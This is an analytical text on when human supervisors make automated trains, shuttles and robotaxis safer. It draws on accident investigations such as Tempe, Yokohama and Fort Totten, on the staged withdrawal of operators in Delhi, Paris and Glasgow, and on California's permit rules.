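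The rule that a supervisor helps while λc exceeds m assumes that λ is the same with and without a supervisor. Uber, however, accepted a car with fewer safeguards because it relied on the supervisor, and this raised λ. A fairer comparison is between the supervised car and the car that Uber would have been willing to run unsupervised. A supervisor can therefore raise the risk without ever touching the controls.

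Canellas and Haga describe this kind of arrangement as a team of two in which only one member has the instructions. The other must finish the job without notice if the first can't, and takes all the blame if the team fails. They argue that car makers cannot blame crashes on inattentive drivers, because decades of research had made such crashes foreseeable. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, and its lack of measures against complacency, as contributing causes. Blame does not affect the formula's catch probability, which depends on the employer's checks, staffing and warnings as well as on the person in the seat.

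After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes and notifies a manager when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also fixed the conflict with Volvo's emergency braking system, kept the braking system on, and removed the one-second wait. Together, these changes raise c and lower λ.

### Having enough time

Some failures leave too little time even for an alert supervisor, as in the 2009 collision near Fort Totten in Washington. A train moving at speed v travels vt during the supervisor's reaction time t, then v²/2a while braking at deceleration a. At 80 km/h, with a reaction time of two seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the total is 44 + 247 = 291 metres. If a curve hides the danger until it is 200 metres away, the supervisor cannot prevent a collision.

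Attention still affects how bad the collision is. In this example, a supervisor who takes two seconds to react hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h, while one who brakes instantly hits it at about 35 km/h, with roughly half the energy. The formula counts both as failures to prevent the collision, so it understates the value of a quick response.

A person who has not been following events takes longer to respond. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, gives this as a reason to doubt that people can serve as a fallback for automated cars. A warning helps only if it leaves the person enough time to respond, and in the Tempe crash the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

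An employer's instructions can also delay a takeover. Uber expected its drivers to take over when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. This avoids unnecessary takeovers, which have their own risks. But a driver who waits to be sure the car has failed to respond loses some of the few seconds available to act.

### Working controls: Las Vegas, 2017

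On 8 November 2017, a small automated shuttle began carrying the public around downtown Las Vegas. It had no steering wheel or pedals, but an attendant was on board to supervise it. That day, a truck reversing into an alley hit it at low speed.

The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes a supervisor who noticed the danger and had some time, but could do very little. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and slowed down, and was programmed to stop about 3 metres away. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle stopped. The truck kept coming, and the attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant struck the window to get the truck driver's attention. The truck's front tyre hit the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped, but nobody was hurt.

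The attendant needed a hand-held controller to move the shuttle or sound its horn, but it was in a closed storage space at one end of the passenger compartment. The attendant told investigators that there was very little time to switch to manual driving, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. The operating company, Keolis, confirmed that this was its policy. But when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told the federal road safety agency that trained drivers would be placed where they could take control if needed.

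The NTSB mainly blamed the truck driver for backing into the alley and assuming the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's lack of ready access to manual control as a contributing cause. Keolis then told its attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

Eleven seconds might not have been long enough for the supervisor to take manual control and reverse the shuttle to safety, but a supervisor already holding the controller could have sounded the horn almost immediately. The only emergency control within reach was a stop button, and the shuttle was already stopping. A stop button protects against dangers ahead of a moving vehicle, which are most of the dangers on a railway, but not against another vehicle approaching a stationary one.

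### Permission to act: Shady Grove, 1996

At about 10:40 p.m. on 6 January 1996, during a snowstorm, a Washington Metro train failed to stop at Shady Grove, the last station on the Red Line. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* records that it ran past the platform and about 470 feet (143 metres) into the yard beyond, where it hit an empty train. The operator died. The two passengers were unhurt, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to Metro.

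The train was driving itself, and Metro's policy was to keep trains in automatic mode even in snow. Operators could see that the rails were slippery and had controls for driving by hand, but were not allowed to use them. A train has to start braking earlier on slippery rails. From 60 km/h, it needs 139 metres to stop at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and 278 metres if the rails allow only half that deceleration. An operator who was free to drive by hand could have approached the station more slowly.

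When the rails are slippery, the operator needs permission to change how the train runs before an emergency begins. Once the train is sliding past a platform, pressing a stop button may achieve nothing because the brakes are already losing their grip. But a control room has the least reason to give that permission while everything still appears normal.

### Accidents that people add

A railway still has a reason to restrict driving by hand, because a person can make mistakes that the automation would not. In November 2004, for example, an operator was driving an empty train by hand up a slope on the same Red Line of Washington's Metro when it began to roll backwards. The NTSB's *Collision Between Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Trains* reports that it rolled about 2,246 feet (685 metres) and struck a train at Woodley Park station at about 36 mph. Emergency services took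 about 20 people to hospital.

The trains had no rollback protection when an operator drove them manually, and the NTSB also treated the operator's performance as a safety issue. If the train gathered speed steadily, it rolled for well over a minute, which was ample time to brake. Switching to manual control had therefore removed a safeguard while making safety depend more on the operator's attention.

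A ban on manual driving kept c low at Shady Grove, while manual driving added to m at Woodley Park. A railway can't always trust either the operator or the machine, but it can let operators do things that are nearly always safe, such as stopping or slowing down, and keep train protection working whoever is driving.

The worst recent case happened on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya Line, which normally runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021, an employee was driving an empty train by hand after a fault when it collided head-on in a tunnel with an automated train carrying passengers. The collision injured more than 200 people, dozens of them seriously. Malaysia's transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, later said investigators had found that the employee set off in the wrong direction.

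The employee was on the empty train to move it after the fault, not to watch the automation. But a line without drivers still needs people who can do this, so taking supervisors off the trains does not eliminate human error. It may also leave manual driving to people who rarely do it, in unusual conditions and possibly without the protection that covers normal running. A railway that compares the risks of attended and unattended running should include these movements in both.

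### Is mixed control less safe than full automation?

Honolulu opened Skyline, an elevated driverless line, in 2023. Its project director, Vance Tsuda, claims that systems mixing human and automatic control are less safe than completely automated ones. He argues that a person is far more likely to overlook something like an open door and clear the train to leave too early (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). He also says the line has had no crashes or injuries associated with automation.

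That record is too short to support the claim. By the rule of three, no accidents in three years is compatible with a true rate of up to one a year. The record also covers only one kind of railway, so it can't show how a mixed system would have performed on the same line. Tsuda is also speaking for a project that has already chosen full automation.

Whether a supervisor makes a train's departure safer depends on how the person and the machine share the decision. Suppose that a person overlooks an open door once in 1,000 times, that a door circuit fails to detect it once in a million, and that their errors are independent. If the person alone decides, the train leaves once in every 1,000 times that a door is open. If the circuit alone decides, it leaves once in a million. If both must agree, it leaves once in a billion. If approval from either is enough, it leaves slightly more than once in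 1,000 times, which is less safe than letting the person or the circuit decide alone.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person who sees a light confirming that the doors are shut may stop checking them. The second check would then add very little safety, but it wouldn't reduce it. The mixed system becomes dangerous when the person can overrule the machine. The British rail regulator's ban on sending off an unattended train with a blocked door prevents this error.

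Tsuda's claim is therefore reasonable for tasks that a simple sensor does better than a person, if the person's decision replaces the sensor's. It is much weaker for spotting hazards that no sensor on the line can detect. An elevated line has few such hazards, but on a rural line with dozens of level crossings, removing the person at the front would raise the risk unless the railway first installed a substitute.

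MITRE makes a more cautious version of the same claim about cars, suggesting that systems which rely on a human fallback "might actually be more dangerous" than fully automated ones, because people need time to understand the situation and often lack training. This compares two different machines. A fully automated car has to handle its own failures, so its λ must be low before anyone can responsibly put it on the road. Removing the supervisor from a car that still needs one does not lower its λ. In the middle row of the table, it would set m to 1 and raise accidents from 9 to 20 per 100,000 hours.

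## How railways withdraw the operator, and when they put one back

A railway that removes the operators from all its trains at once may discover some of the tasks they performed only after they are gone. Railways therefore usually withdraw operators in steps, each leaving them a little less able to intervene. After an accident, railways sometimes reverse the last few steps.

### The usual sequence

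| Stage | Staff on board | What the railway can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Empty test running | Engineers, or nobody | Whether the trains, signalling and doors work together |
| Trial running of the full timetable, without passengers | The same as on the first day of service | Whether staff can run the line and cope with breakdowns |
| Passenger service with a driver in the cab | A driver who can take over at once | How the automation copes with crowds and bad weather |
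| Passenger service with staff anywhere on the train | One person, often away from the controls | Whether the train still needs someone watching the track |
| Passenger service with staff on some trains | Nobody on the other trains | Whether the control room can deal with faults on an unattended train |
| Unattended service | Nobody | How often a problem arises that staff used to deal with unnoticed |

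Railways often skip or reorder these stages. Glasgow, for example, put its new trains into passenger service with drivers well before it had finished testing the signalling that will let them run unattended.

Much of the formal evidence comes from trial running. UITP recommends that an operator-led team run the trial while a board of the operator, suppliers and public authorities follows its progress. A separate body, such as the transport authority, then decides whether to license the line. This decision needs to be independent because the operator and suppliers both want the line to open.

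The trial evidence includes daily reports on how much of the planned service ran, every safety incident, and every deviation from the safety procedures. Depending on the contract, the trial may continue until the service reaches an agreed level of availability. Measuring availability is a sensible way to test whether passengers will get a dependable service, but it reveals little about rare dangers, because a train with a hidden fault can still run on time. The train that crashed in Yokohama in 2019 had run all day without a delay or an alarm.

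UITP's guidance only covers the period up to the start of passenger service, when many lines still have staff on every train. To decide whether those staff can leave, a regulator would need to know how often they still had to act, what would have happened if they hadn't, and how long it takes to get someone to a train that has failed between stations.

### Delhi's Magenta Line

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, inaugurated driverless trains on Delhi's 37-kilometre Magenta Line on 28 December 2020, according to Udayavani's *Driverless train operations on Pink Line flagged off* (2021). The trains drove themselves, but operators stayed on board for more than four years after the ceremony. The metro company withdrew them in these stages, which an official described in Metro Vaartha's *Pink line to go driverless*:

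| Stage | Date | Where the operators were |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From May 2024 | In the cab, while the company removed the cab's partition doors and gradually covered the driving console |
| 2 | By August 2024 | Anywhere on the train |
| 3A | From August 2024 | On every other train |
| 3B | From May 2025 | On no trains |

In Stage 1, the operator stayed in the usual place but had to uncover the console before driving. This makes taking over slower, so the stage can reveal whether the service still depends on occasional manual driving. It also prepares for when the front of the train is open to passengers and nobody is there to keep them away from the controls.

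Once operators could walk around the train, nobody was watching the track all the time. Operators could still reset a door or help a sick passenger, but they were much less likely to see a person on the line. The Magenta Line was then in effect running at GoA3.

With operators on alternate trains, half the trains ran unattended. This is the first stage that tests whether the control room can manage without an operator on board. It also has a practical advantage over removing every operator at once, because if an unattended train breaks down, the trains immediately ahead and behind should each have an operator, who may be able to reach it sooner than staff from a depot.

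The company spent about three months on the first two stages and about nine on Stage 3A. Giving Stage 3A more time seems right, because the company could learn the most about running without staff from the half-staffed service.

The Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety approved every stage. The official's account gives the dates of the stages but not the commissioner's conditions or the results that met them. It is therefore good evidence of outside oversight, but it doesn't show how demanding that oversight was.

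Automatic running began on Delhi's Pink Line in November 2021, again with an operator on board. The same staged withdrawal started in March 2025 and reached Stage 2 by June, according to Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Now Fully Driverless*. In August 2025 the company expected to remove the last operators within three or four months, and Metro Rail Today also gave the end of 2025 as the target. On that schedule, the withdrawal would take eight or nine months, compared with a year on the Magenta Line.

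### Paris Line 4

Paris withdrew the drivers from Line 4 of its metro train by train. On 12 September 2023, four driverless trains began running among others that people still drove by hand. Just over four months later, on 19 January 2024, the operator, RATP, announced that all 52 trains had changed over, according to the International Railway Journal.

Mixed running limits the damage from a fault in the new system, which at first could affect only four trains in 52, but it doesn't protect the passengers on those four. In Delhi's first two stages, every train kept someone who could help if the automation failed. The Paris approach requires more confidence on the first day than Delhi's, which lets the metro operator build some of that confidence along the way.

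RATP had reasons to be confident. It had already converted Line 1, and some of Line 4's trains were types it had first used on Line 14, which has been driverless since it opened in 1998. Work on Line 4 had also begun in 2016. Contractors raised the platforms, fitted screen doors at all 29 stations, rebuilt the control centre, and installed new signalling on the route and the trains, all without major closures. The line carries 700,000 passengers a day, and its conversion cost €480 million.

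### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Freight railways don't have to manage passenger doors or evacuation. The mining company Rio Tinto began running iron ore trains automatically in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, in early 2017, with drivers on board. That October it ran one for nearly 100 kilometres with nobody on board. By then, according to the company, its trains were covering about half their total distance in automatic mode. Australia's rail safety regulator approved unattended operation in May 2018.

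The share of distance that trains run automatically shows how far a transition has progressed, but it doesn't measure safety. A railway could run 95% of its distance automatically while its drivers prevented a collision every week. The number of times drivers had to step in would be much more informative.

In May 2024, one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains ran into stationary wagons and derailed. A driver might not have prevented this, because heavy trains stop slowly. A loaded train braking at 0.2 metres per second squared needs about 945 metres to stop from 70 km/h. A driver who first saw the wagons 500 metres ahead could have made the collision less severe, but could not have avoided it. The main protection against hitting standing wagons therefore has to be a system that tracks where they are.

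### Glasgow and Bengaluru

The Glasgow Subway shows how long it can take to reach the point where staff can start to leave. Strathclyde Partnership for Transport (SPT), the public body that runs the Subway, originally aimed for unattended trains in 2021 and now aims for 2027. Its page *Subway Modernisation* records the main steps:

- In March 2016, SPT signed a £200 million contract for trains, signalling and equipment.
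- In May 2019, the first new train arrived for testing.
- In December 2021, a new train ran in the tunnels for the first time, overnight.
- In December 2023, the new trains began to carry passengers.
- By the end of June 2024, they were providing the whole service.

The manufacturer had to build the trains specially because of the Subway's unusual size. SPT kept the Subway open while modernising it, so engineers have done much of the testing at night. SPT planned to close the Subway on four Sundays in the summer of 2026 for final tests of the signalling and communications, and to move operations to a new control room at the end of August.

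The platforms are further behind. STV News' *Subway to shut for four Sundays over summer for driverless train trials* reports that all 15 stations need protective doors before unattended running can begin, and that only three had them when SPT announced the closures. If the other 12 take as long as the first three, the 2027 date will be hard to meet even if the trains perform well.

Bengaluru is also waiting for screen doors. NYOOOZ reports that the city's 2028 date is only for trials, so a comparison with Delhi should use 2028 as the start of the process rather than the year the operators leave.

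### Why some transitions look fast

The figures for Paris, Delhi and Glasgow look very different depending on where the clock starts.

| Line | Start of project or service | First passenger trains without an operator | All trains without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 4 | Conversion work began in 2016 | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Delhi Magenta Line | First section opened in 2017 | August 2024 | May 2025 |
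| Glasgow Subway | Main contract signed in 2016 | Planned for 2027 | Planned for 2027 |

Paris took four months to go from its first driverless trains to a fully driverless line, and Delhi took nine months. But both had taken about seven years to reach their first driverless trains. The Paris changeover was quick largely because RATP had done the slow work beforehand, while people were still driving the trains.

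Railways don't always withdraw the operator as soon as the equipment is ready. Delhi's trains drove themselves in passenger service for more than three years before the company began to cover the consoles. The company said it kept operators on the Pink Line for reassurance, which may explain part of that wait.

Experience probably helps as well. RATP was converting its second line, and Delhi planned to complete its second withdrawal faster than its first. Glasgow is attempting something no other British system has done, and is using its first trains of this kind. Old lines also have to fit the work around a daily service, although Paris still managed a fast changeover at the end.

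A slow transition isn't necessarily a safer one. Extra years with an operator on board help only if someone studies what the operator does.

### Yokohama, 2019: the train that went backwards

The Kanazawa Seaside Line is a 10.8-kilometre elevated line in Yokohama. Its small, rubber-tyred trains run back and forth between two termini. The line opened in 1989 and began running trains unattended in 1994. According to the operator, it had no accidents in its first 30 years.

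A train due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita at 8:15 p.m. on 1 June 2019 set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the track at 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The buffers could safely stop a train at up to 10 km/h, so this one hit them with about six times the energy they could safely absorb.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a single wire. Two wires told the motors which way to turn, one for outbound journeys and one for inbound. In the first carriage, the outbound wire lay against the sharp edge of a steel beam, probably since the manufacturer had built the train in 2013. Vibration slowly wore away its insulation, which was 0.4 millimetres thick. The failure then unfolded over about an hour:

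1. On an outbound trip that left Shin-Sugita at 7:15 p.m., the bare wire touched the steel, short-circuited and broke. The motor controller no longer had a direction command, but its memory kept the last direction, which was still the right one. The train carried on normally.
2. At the other terminus, the train changed direction. The inbound wire was intact, so the train returned to Shin-Sugita as planned.
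3. At Shin-Sugita, the automatic system again commanded the outbound direction. The broken wire could not carry the command, so the motor controller kept the last direction, inbound.
4. The on-board computer confirmed to the equipment in the station that the train was set to go outbound. It was checking a different wire, which selected the leading cab.
5. The station equipment gave permission to depart, and the train accelerated towards the buffers.

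Three safeguards did not stop the train. Its function for detecting backward movement worked only if the motors had a direction command to compare the movement with. The train protection system could stop a train that ran past the end of the platform, but the protected stretch began 24.6 metres behind the train's active antenna. The buffers were only 24.5 metres behind the train, so it would hit them before the antenna reached that stretch. The circuit breaker did not cut the power when the wire short-circuited because its rating was too high for it to react to such a brief surge.

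The fault was also nearly impossible to find in advance. A monthly inspection 11 days earlier had rated the wiring as good, because the damage was in a narrow space behind other equipment and the wire still worked. The train had covered about 522,000 kilometres, which is about 20,000 hours at an average of 25 km/h, so no realistic trial would have run the train long enough to wear through the wire.

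### How the driver's job went missing

A design review could have found the danger before the wire broke. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the line's older trains did not have the memory, so they would have stayed still if the wire had failed. The motor controller in the newer trains came from a manufacturer that supplied ordinary railways. On most ordinary trains, the motors can't get the command to accelerate unless they also have a direction.

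The engineers originally planned a better check, in which the on-board computer would report the state of the two direction wires themselves. But a train that stopped slightly too far along the platform sometimes had to inch backwards, and then the state of the wires would not match the direction commanded from the station. To avoid these false errors, the railway and the manufacturer agreed to report the state of the cab-selection wire instead. The change was reasonable, but it removed a check that would have kept the train in the station.

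The safety board also points out that if a train with a crew starts in the wrong direction, the railway expects someone on board to notice and stop it, whereas an unattended train has to detect this itself. The newer trains could not do so. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) likewise traces the motor controller's design to trains with drivers. The designers had therefore kept a component that relied on a driver without adding anything to do the driver's part in keeping it safe.

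This also shows a limit of withdrawing staff in stages. The line had finished moving to unattended running 17 years before the first of its newer trains carried passengers in 2011, so anything the railway had learned with staff on board came from different trains. A new type of train can make a railway depend on a driver again, so the railway may need to repeat some of the attended stages when it replaces its fleet.

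The control room staff didn't make up for the missing driver. Three people were on duty, two of them watching the trains. They had no warning before departure, and Myanmar Digital News reported that they became aware of the problem only when the collision triggered an emergency stop. This is weak evidence of inattention, because the train was moving for only about eight seconds and the controllers' screens showed many trains and stations.

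Station staff reached the passengers three minutes after the crash, and an ambulance crew arrived 12 minutes later. They responded quickly partly because Shin-Sugita was one of only three stations on the line with staff. Even there, there were too few people to record who had been hurt, and the company later prepared contact cards to hand out after any similar accident.

### Would a driver have stopped the Yokohama train?

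A driver would have had a few seconds to brake. If the train accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, it would have covered the 24.5 metres to the buffers in seven seconds and hit them at about 25 km/h, which roughly matches the recorder data. If the brakes could slow the train at the same rate, a driver who braked within just under five seconds would have stopped short of the buffers.

This is probably enough time for someone in the cab to react, since they would expect the train to move forwards and would see the platform sliding past the wrong way. An operator elsewhere on the train, as in Delhi's Stage 2, might have felt the movement but had no brake within reach. The accident is therefore one of the better examples of a failure that a driver could have caught, although the driver would have had to be paying attention after years in which nothing had gone wrong.

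Drivers returned to the line three days later, on 4 June, and drove by hand with train protection still working. The company also made the trains accelerate more gently when leaving stations, according to The Japan Times, which gave drivers more time to react. Halving the acceleration, for example, would increase the time available to notice a wrong start and brake from about five seconds to about eight.

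Driving the trains manually was a good temporary measure, but the line didn't have enough drivers to continue. Yokohama's city government reported in July that the trains were providing about 65% of their usual capacity, and that the line could return to 100% only by running automatically again. The national government had to agree before automatic operation could resume.

### How Yokohama ended the driver's return

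The transport minister's condition was that the company find the cause and prevent the same thing from happening again. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism convened a panel of academics, researchers and operators of driverless lines, which met three times in five weeks. It accepted four changes:

- The train cannot depart if neither direction wire is live, and the station equipment checks those wires instead of the cab-selection wire.
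- The motors turn only if they have a direction command.
- The train protection system applies the emergency brake if the train moves without a direction command.
- The trains no longer back up automatically to correct their position at a platform, which removes another way for a faulty relay to send one backwards. Staff do this by hand.

The panel called these changes effective because the Railway Technical Research Institute had evaluated them and other driverless lines already used similar measures. The second reason is stronger because it rests on years of service elsewhere. The evaluation was not fully independent, since two of the institute's staff sat on the panel, as did a director of the company that ran the line.

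The line then repeated the withdrawal sequence in shortened form. Automatic trains returned on 31 August with safety staff on board. On 6 September, they resumed running unattended, with staff watching from the platforms at the termini, according to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism.

Six days with staff on board could reveal little about rare faults, so the case for resuming depended on the engineering fix. This was reasonable because investigators had found a specific mechanism, and engineers could test the fix by cutting off the direction command and checking that the train stayed still. The company also protected the wiring on its other trains of the same type and analysed the rest of the automatic system for hazards. The safety board published its final report more than a year after unattended running resumed.

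Elsewhere in Japan, the ministry told the other operators of driverless lines to watch for trouble at their termini. Some posted staff on the platforms where trains change direction, rather than putting a driver on every train. At its first meeting, the panel found that a broken wire would leave these operators' trains standing still, and agreed that they could withdraw the platform staff. Control room staff watched departures more closely until the panel had checked for other ways that a train could reverse. These measures cost less than bringing back drivers, and better suited a danger that arose at only a few known places.

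### Osaka, 1993

Someone on board might also have caught Osaka's 1993 overrun. A driver who knew the route would expect braking to begin at a certain point, and could have stepped in if the train passed it without slowing.

To stop the train after noticing the problem, the driver would also have needed an emergency brake that did not depend on the faulty relays, which probably blocked the command to brake. A person on board is a useful backup for a failure like Osaka's only if the railway gives them a separate way to stop the train. An automatic system that checks whether a train is slowing down, and applies the emergency brake if it isn't, would do the same job without relying on anyone's attention.

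### Washington's fifteen years of manual driving

Washington's Metro had run trains with automatic features since it opened in 1976, always with an operator on board. After the fatal collision near Fort Totten in 2009, these operators went back to driving manually, whereas in Yokohama operators returned to trains that had been running without them.

This did not repair the signalling fault that caused the collision. Faulty signalling misleads a person as easily as a computer, at least until the train ahead comes into sight.

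Manual driving might have helped a little from that point on. People tend to respond faster when driving than when watching a machine drive, and braking even a second sooner would somewhat reduce the speed of a collision. But manual driving also introduces human mistakes. Five years earlier, a Metro train under manual control had rolled backwards into another at Woodley Park. The switch to manual driving made sense as a precaution while engineers looked for the fault and checked whether it existed elsewhere, but keeping it for the next fifteen years is much harder to justify as a response to Fort Totten.

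Metro restored automatic driving on the Red Line in 2024 and on its other lines in 2025. Fortune reports that Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, acknowledges that the crash "paralyzed" its plans for many years.

A driver could probably have prevented Yokohama's accident and had much less chance of preventing Washington's collision at Fort Totten, yet Yokohama ended manual driving after three months and Washington kept it for fifteen years. The difference may have more to do with staffing than with safety. Yokohama didn't have enough drivers to run a full service, so the company had a strong reason to fix the fault and prove it was fixed. Washington already had an operator on every train, so it could continue manual driving indefinitely.

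Metro has advanced a plan that could allow the Red Line, where the Fort Totten collision happened, to run unattended as early as 2033. The plan still faces financial and technical obstacles. Before approving it, a regulator would need strong evidence that the signalling detects every train, since no staff would be on board to brake if it missed one. The record of the restored automatic service will provide little of that evidence, because automatic driving can work perfectly for years before the signalling fails.

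## Safety drivers in robotaxis, trucks and buses

Companies that make self-driving cars and trucks withdraw people in much the same order as railways do, but they have less to fall back on if they do it too early. When Yokohama's drivers returned to their trains in 2019, train protection was still operating as a backup, and robotaxis have no equivalent.

Unlike a metro train, a car has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and drivers who break the rules, so its own software has to recognise nearly every hazard. Automatic emergency braking helps, but only with hazards the car's sensors detect. Stopping is also less safe on a road. When a train stops, the signalling keeps the next train away, but a car that stops in a freeway lane depends on the drivers behind noticing it. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver 60 metres back would reach it in about two seconds.

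Road vehicles also change faster than trains. Companies train much of a robotaxi's software on recorded driving and replace it often, so nobody can predict everything a new version will do. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, first ran a car on public roads without an operator in Austin, Texas, in 2015. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers only later cars, because the vehicle and its operating domain had since changed.

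### The safety driver's job

Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China in 2022 for their paper *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Most had worked as taxi, truck or ride-hailing drivers. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months and moved from the classroom to a closed course, then to public roads beside an experienced colleague. One driver had to pass three exams and said about half the group failed.

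A safety driver has to keep judging whether the car can handle what is coming, and brake, accelerate or steer if it can't. Some work alone and others with an engineer. They may also have to record data or help fix faults. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, half as long as Helsinki's metro drivers did.

Engineers study each takeover to find faults, which gives companies a reason to discourage early ones. One driver's employer wanted safety drivers to wait longer before intervening so that engineers could see what the car would do. Another driver's boss insisted that drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. These two companies would record different numbers of takeovers even with identical cars, so the count partly reflects company policy.

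The drivers said that in an emergency they forgot the policy and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. This habit should prevent some crashes that a more trusting supervisor would not, but it also makes drivers more likely to override a car that was about to do the right thing.

Each software update makes some of a safety driver's experience outdated. One driver needed about a year to get to know the car. Engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what a new version changed, so drivers had to discover its weaknesses in traffic. Once, an engineer said a fault was fixed, and the car then almost hit an obstacle. Drivers may therefore be least likely to catch a fault just after an update, when new faults are most likely to appear.

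Twenty-four of the drivers said that supervising took more attention than driving by hand, and few had noticed their attention fading. This differs from most laboratory results, possibly because the drivers worked in short turns on busy city streets, in cars that often gave them reason to step in. They also had reason to present themselves well, since eight said that their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. Chu and colleagues accept that some may have been unwilling to admit to lapses.

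### Google's employees stop watching

In 2012 and 2013, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, let Google employees who had not worked on the system use an early version on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that the car was experimental and that cameras were recording them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that some used their phones extensively and some fell asleep for extended periods. Every participant clearly stopped paying attention at least once.

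Careless behaviour appeared in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30 minutes. The extra time for a lapse probably explains only part of this increase. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and people lapsed at a constant rate, the long ones would have had to average about an hour and a half to reach 66%. The pattern was visible within two weeks.

Waymo gives this experience as one reason for building a car that needs no human driver. The company has an interest in that conclusion and doesn't report how many employees took part. The employees were also amateurs on monotonous roads, so the result applies more directly to owners of Level 2 cars than to trained safety drivers.

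Waymo still uses people to supervise its tests. It calls them autonomous specialists, and contractors employ them. Its programme for managing their fatigue has 20 measures, including several that address problems met earlier with train drivers:

- **Self-rating.** Specialists rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume work. A score of 6 or more is a signal to consider an extra break.
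- **Cameras and human raters.** A camera system warns a specialist who seems drowsy and sends the video to several people, who rate it independently. These people also rate routine video and can't tell which clips the system has flagged.
- **Tasks in the car.** If a specialist has had little to do for a while, the car may ask a question about the driving conditions, which the specialist answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Missed answers can lead to a call from support staff or an instruction to pull over.
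- **A second alert after a takeover.** A specialist who brushes the accelerator by accident can switch the automation off without noticing. If there is no sign that anyone is driving, the car gives another warning.

The tasks in the car are harder to do half-asleep than pressing a dead-man's pedal, because the question varies. Their effect on alertness is short-lived, so the car has to repeat them. The second alert deals with one way supervision itself can cause a crash, which is when the car and the person each leave the driving to the other.

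New specialists start in pairs and move on to working alone with some versions of the software. Waymo found that a second person was not enough protection against fatigue. The colleague sits to one side and can't see the driver's face well. Specialists were also proud of not looking tired, reluctant to report a friend, and tended to assume all was well unless the other person spoke up. This is consistent with the flight-simulator experiment in which pairs did no better than individuals. It doesn't mean that Uber was right to remove the second person before the Tempe crash, since a colleague may still notice a pedestrian or a driver using a phone.

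Favaro and colleagues also criticise industry guidance under which test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. Supervisors have less to do as a prototype improves, so fatigue and complacency may get worse just as the company relaxes its training standards. The paper describes a well-designed programme, but it does not report how many dangerous failures specialists catch, so readers cannot judge how well the programme works.

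### California's three permits

California sets out the road version of the withdrawal sequence in law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company needs three permits, in this order:

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** A car must cover 50,000 test miles at this stage, and a heavy truck 500,000, before the company can move on.
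2. **Testing without a driver.** The vehicle must cover the same distance again.
3. **Deployment.** The company can now run a commercial service. To grant this permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules leave undefined.

A heavy truck therefore needs a million miles in all. At least 200,000 of them must be driven in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). The trade magazine CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 miles may be driven elsewhere, which matches Covington's figure if the limit applies to each stage separately. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

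Driving these distances can reveal that a system is unsafe, but it isn't enough to show that a system is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash is consistent with a true rate as high as one crash every 17,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* gives figures that imply an average American driver would have about 0.1 reported crashes in 50,000 miles. At that rate, even a truck's first 500,000 miles would include only about one reported crash.

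The decision therefore has to depend mainly on the safety case, in which the company argues from evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance and can bring in outside technical help. This process is similar to how railways justify train protection. It differs greatly from the federal system, under which companies may publish a safety self-assessment that the government neither approves nor comments on.

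A company must get its permit modified if it makes any of seven kinds of change, such as a new automation level or new days of operation. The modification comes with further mileage and safety-case requirements. These requirements address the risk that old evidence does not apply to a changed vehicle, but they also give companies a reason to avoid these changes.

Companies with a permit must report collisions, system failures, stuck vehicles, traffic violations and miles driven, though the details depend on the permit. The DMV now also collects data on hard braking, which may reveal near misses that no safety driver noticed. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

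### From the driver's seat to the passenger seat

Chinese cities have used an extra step, in which the supervisor stays in the car but leaves the driver's seat. At the time of the interviews by Chu and colleagues, Chinese rules required a person to supervise any automated car being tested on public roads, whatever its level of automation, but not always from behind the wheel. In April 2022, Beijing let two developers, Baidu and Pony.ai, carry passengers in part of the city with the driver's seat empty, as long as a safety officer sat in the front passenger seat. That August, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with no staff in the car, within limited areas and hours. Beijing allowed rides without staff on board from March 2023.

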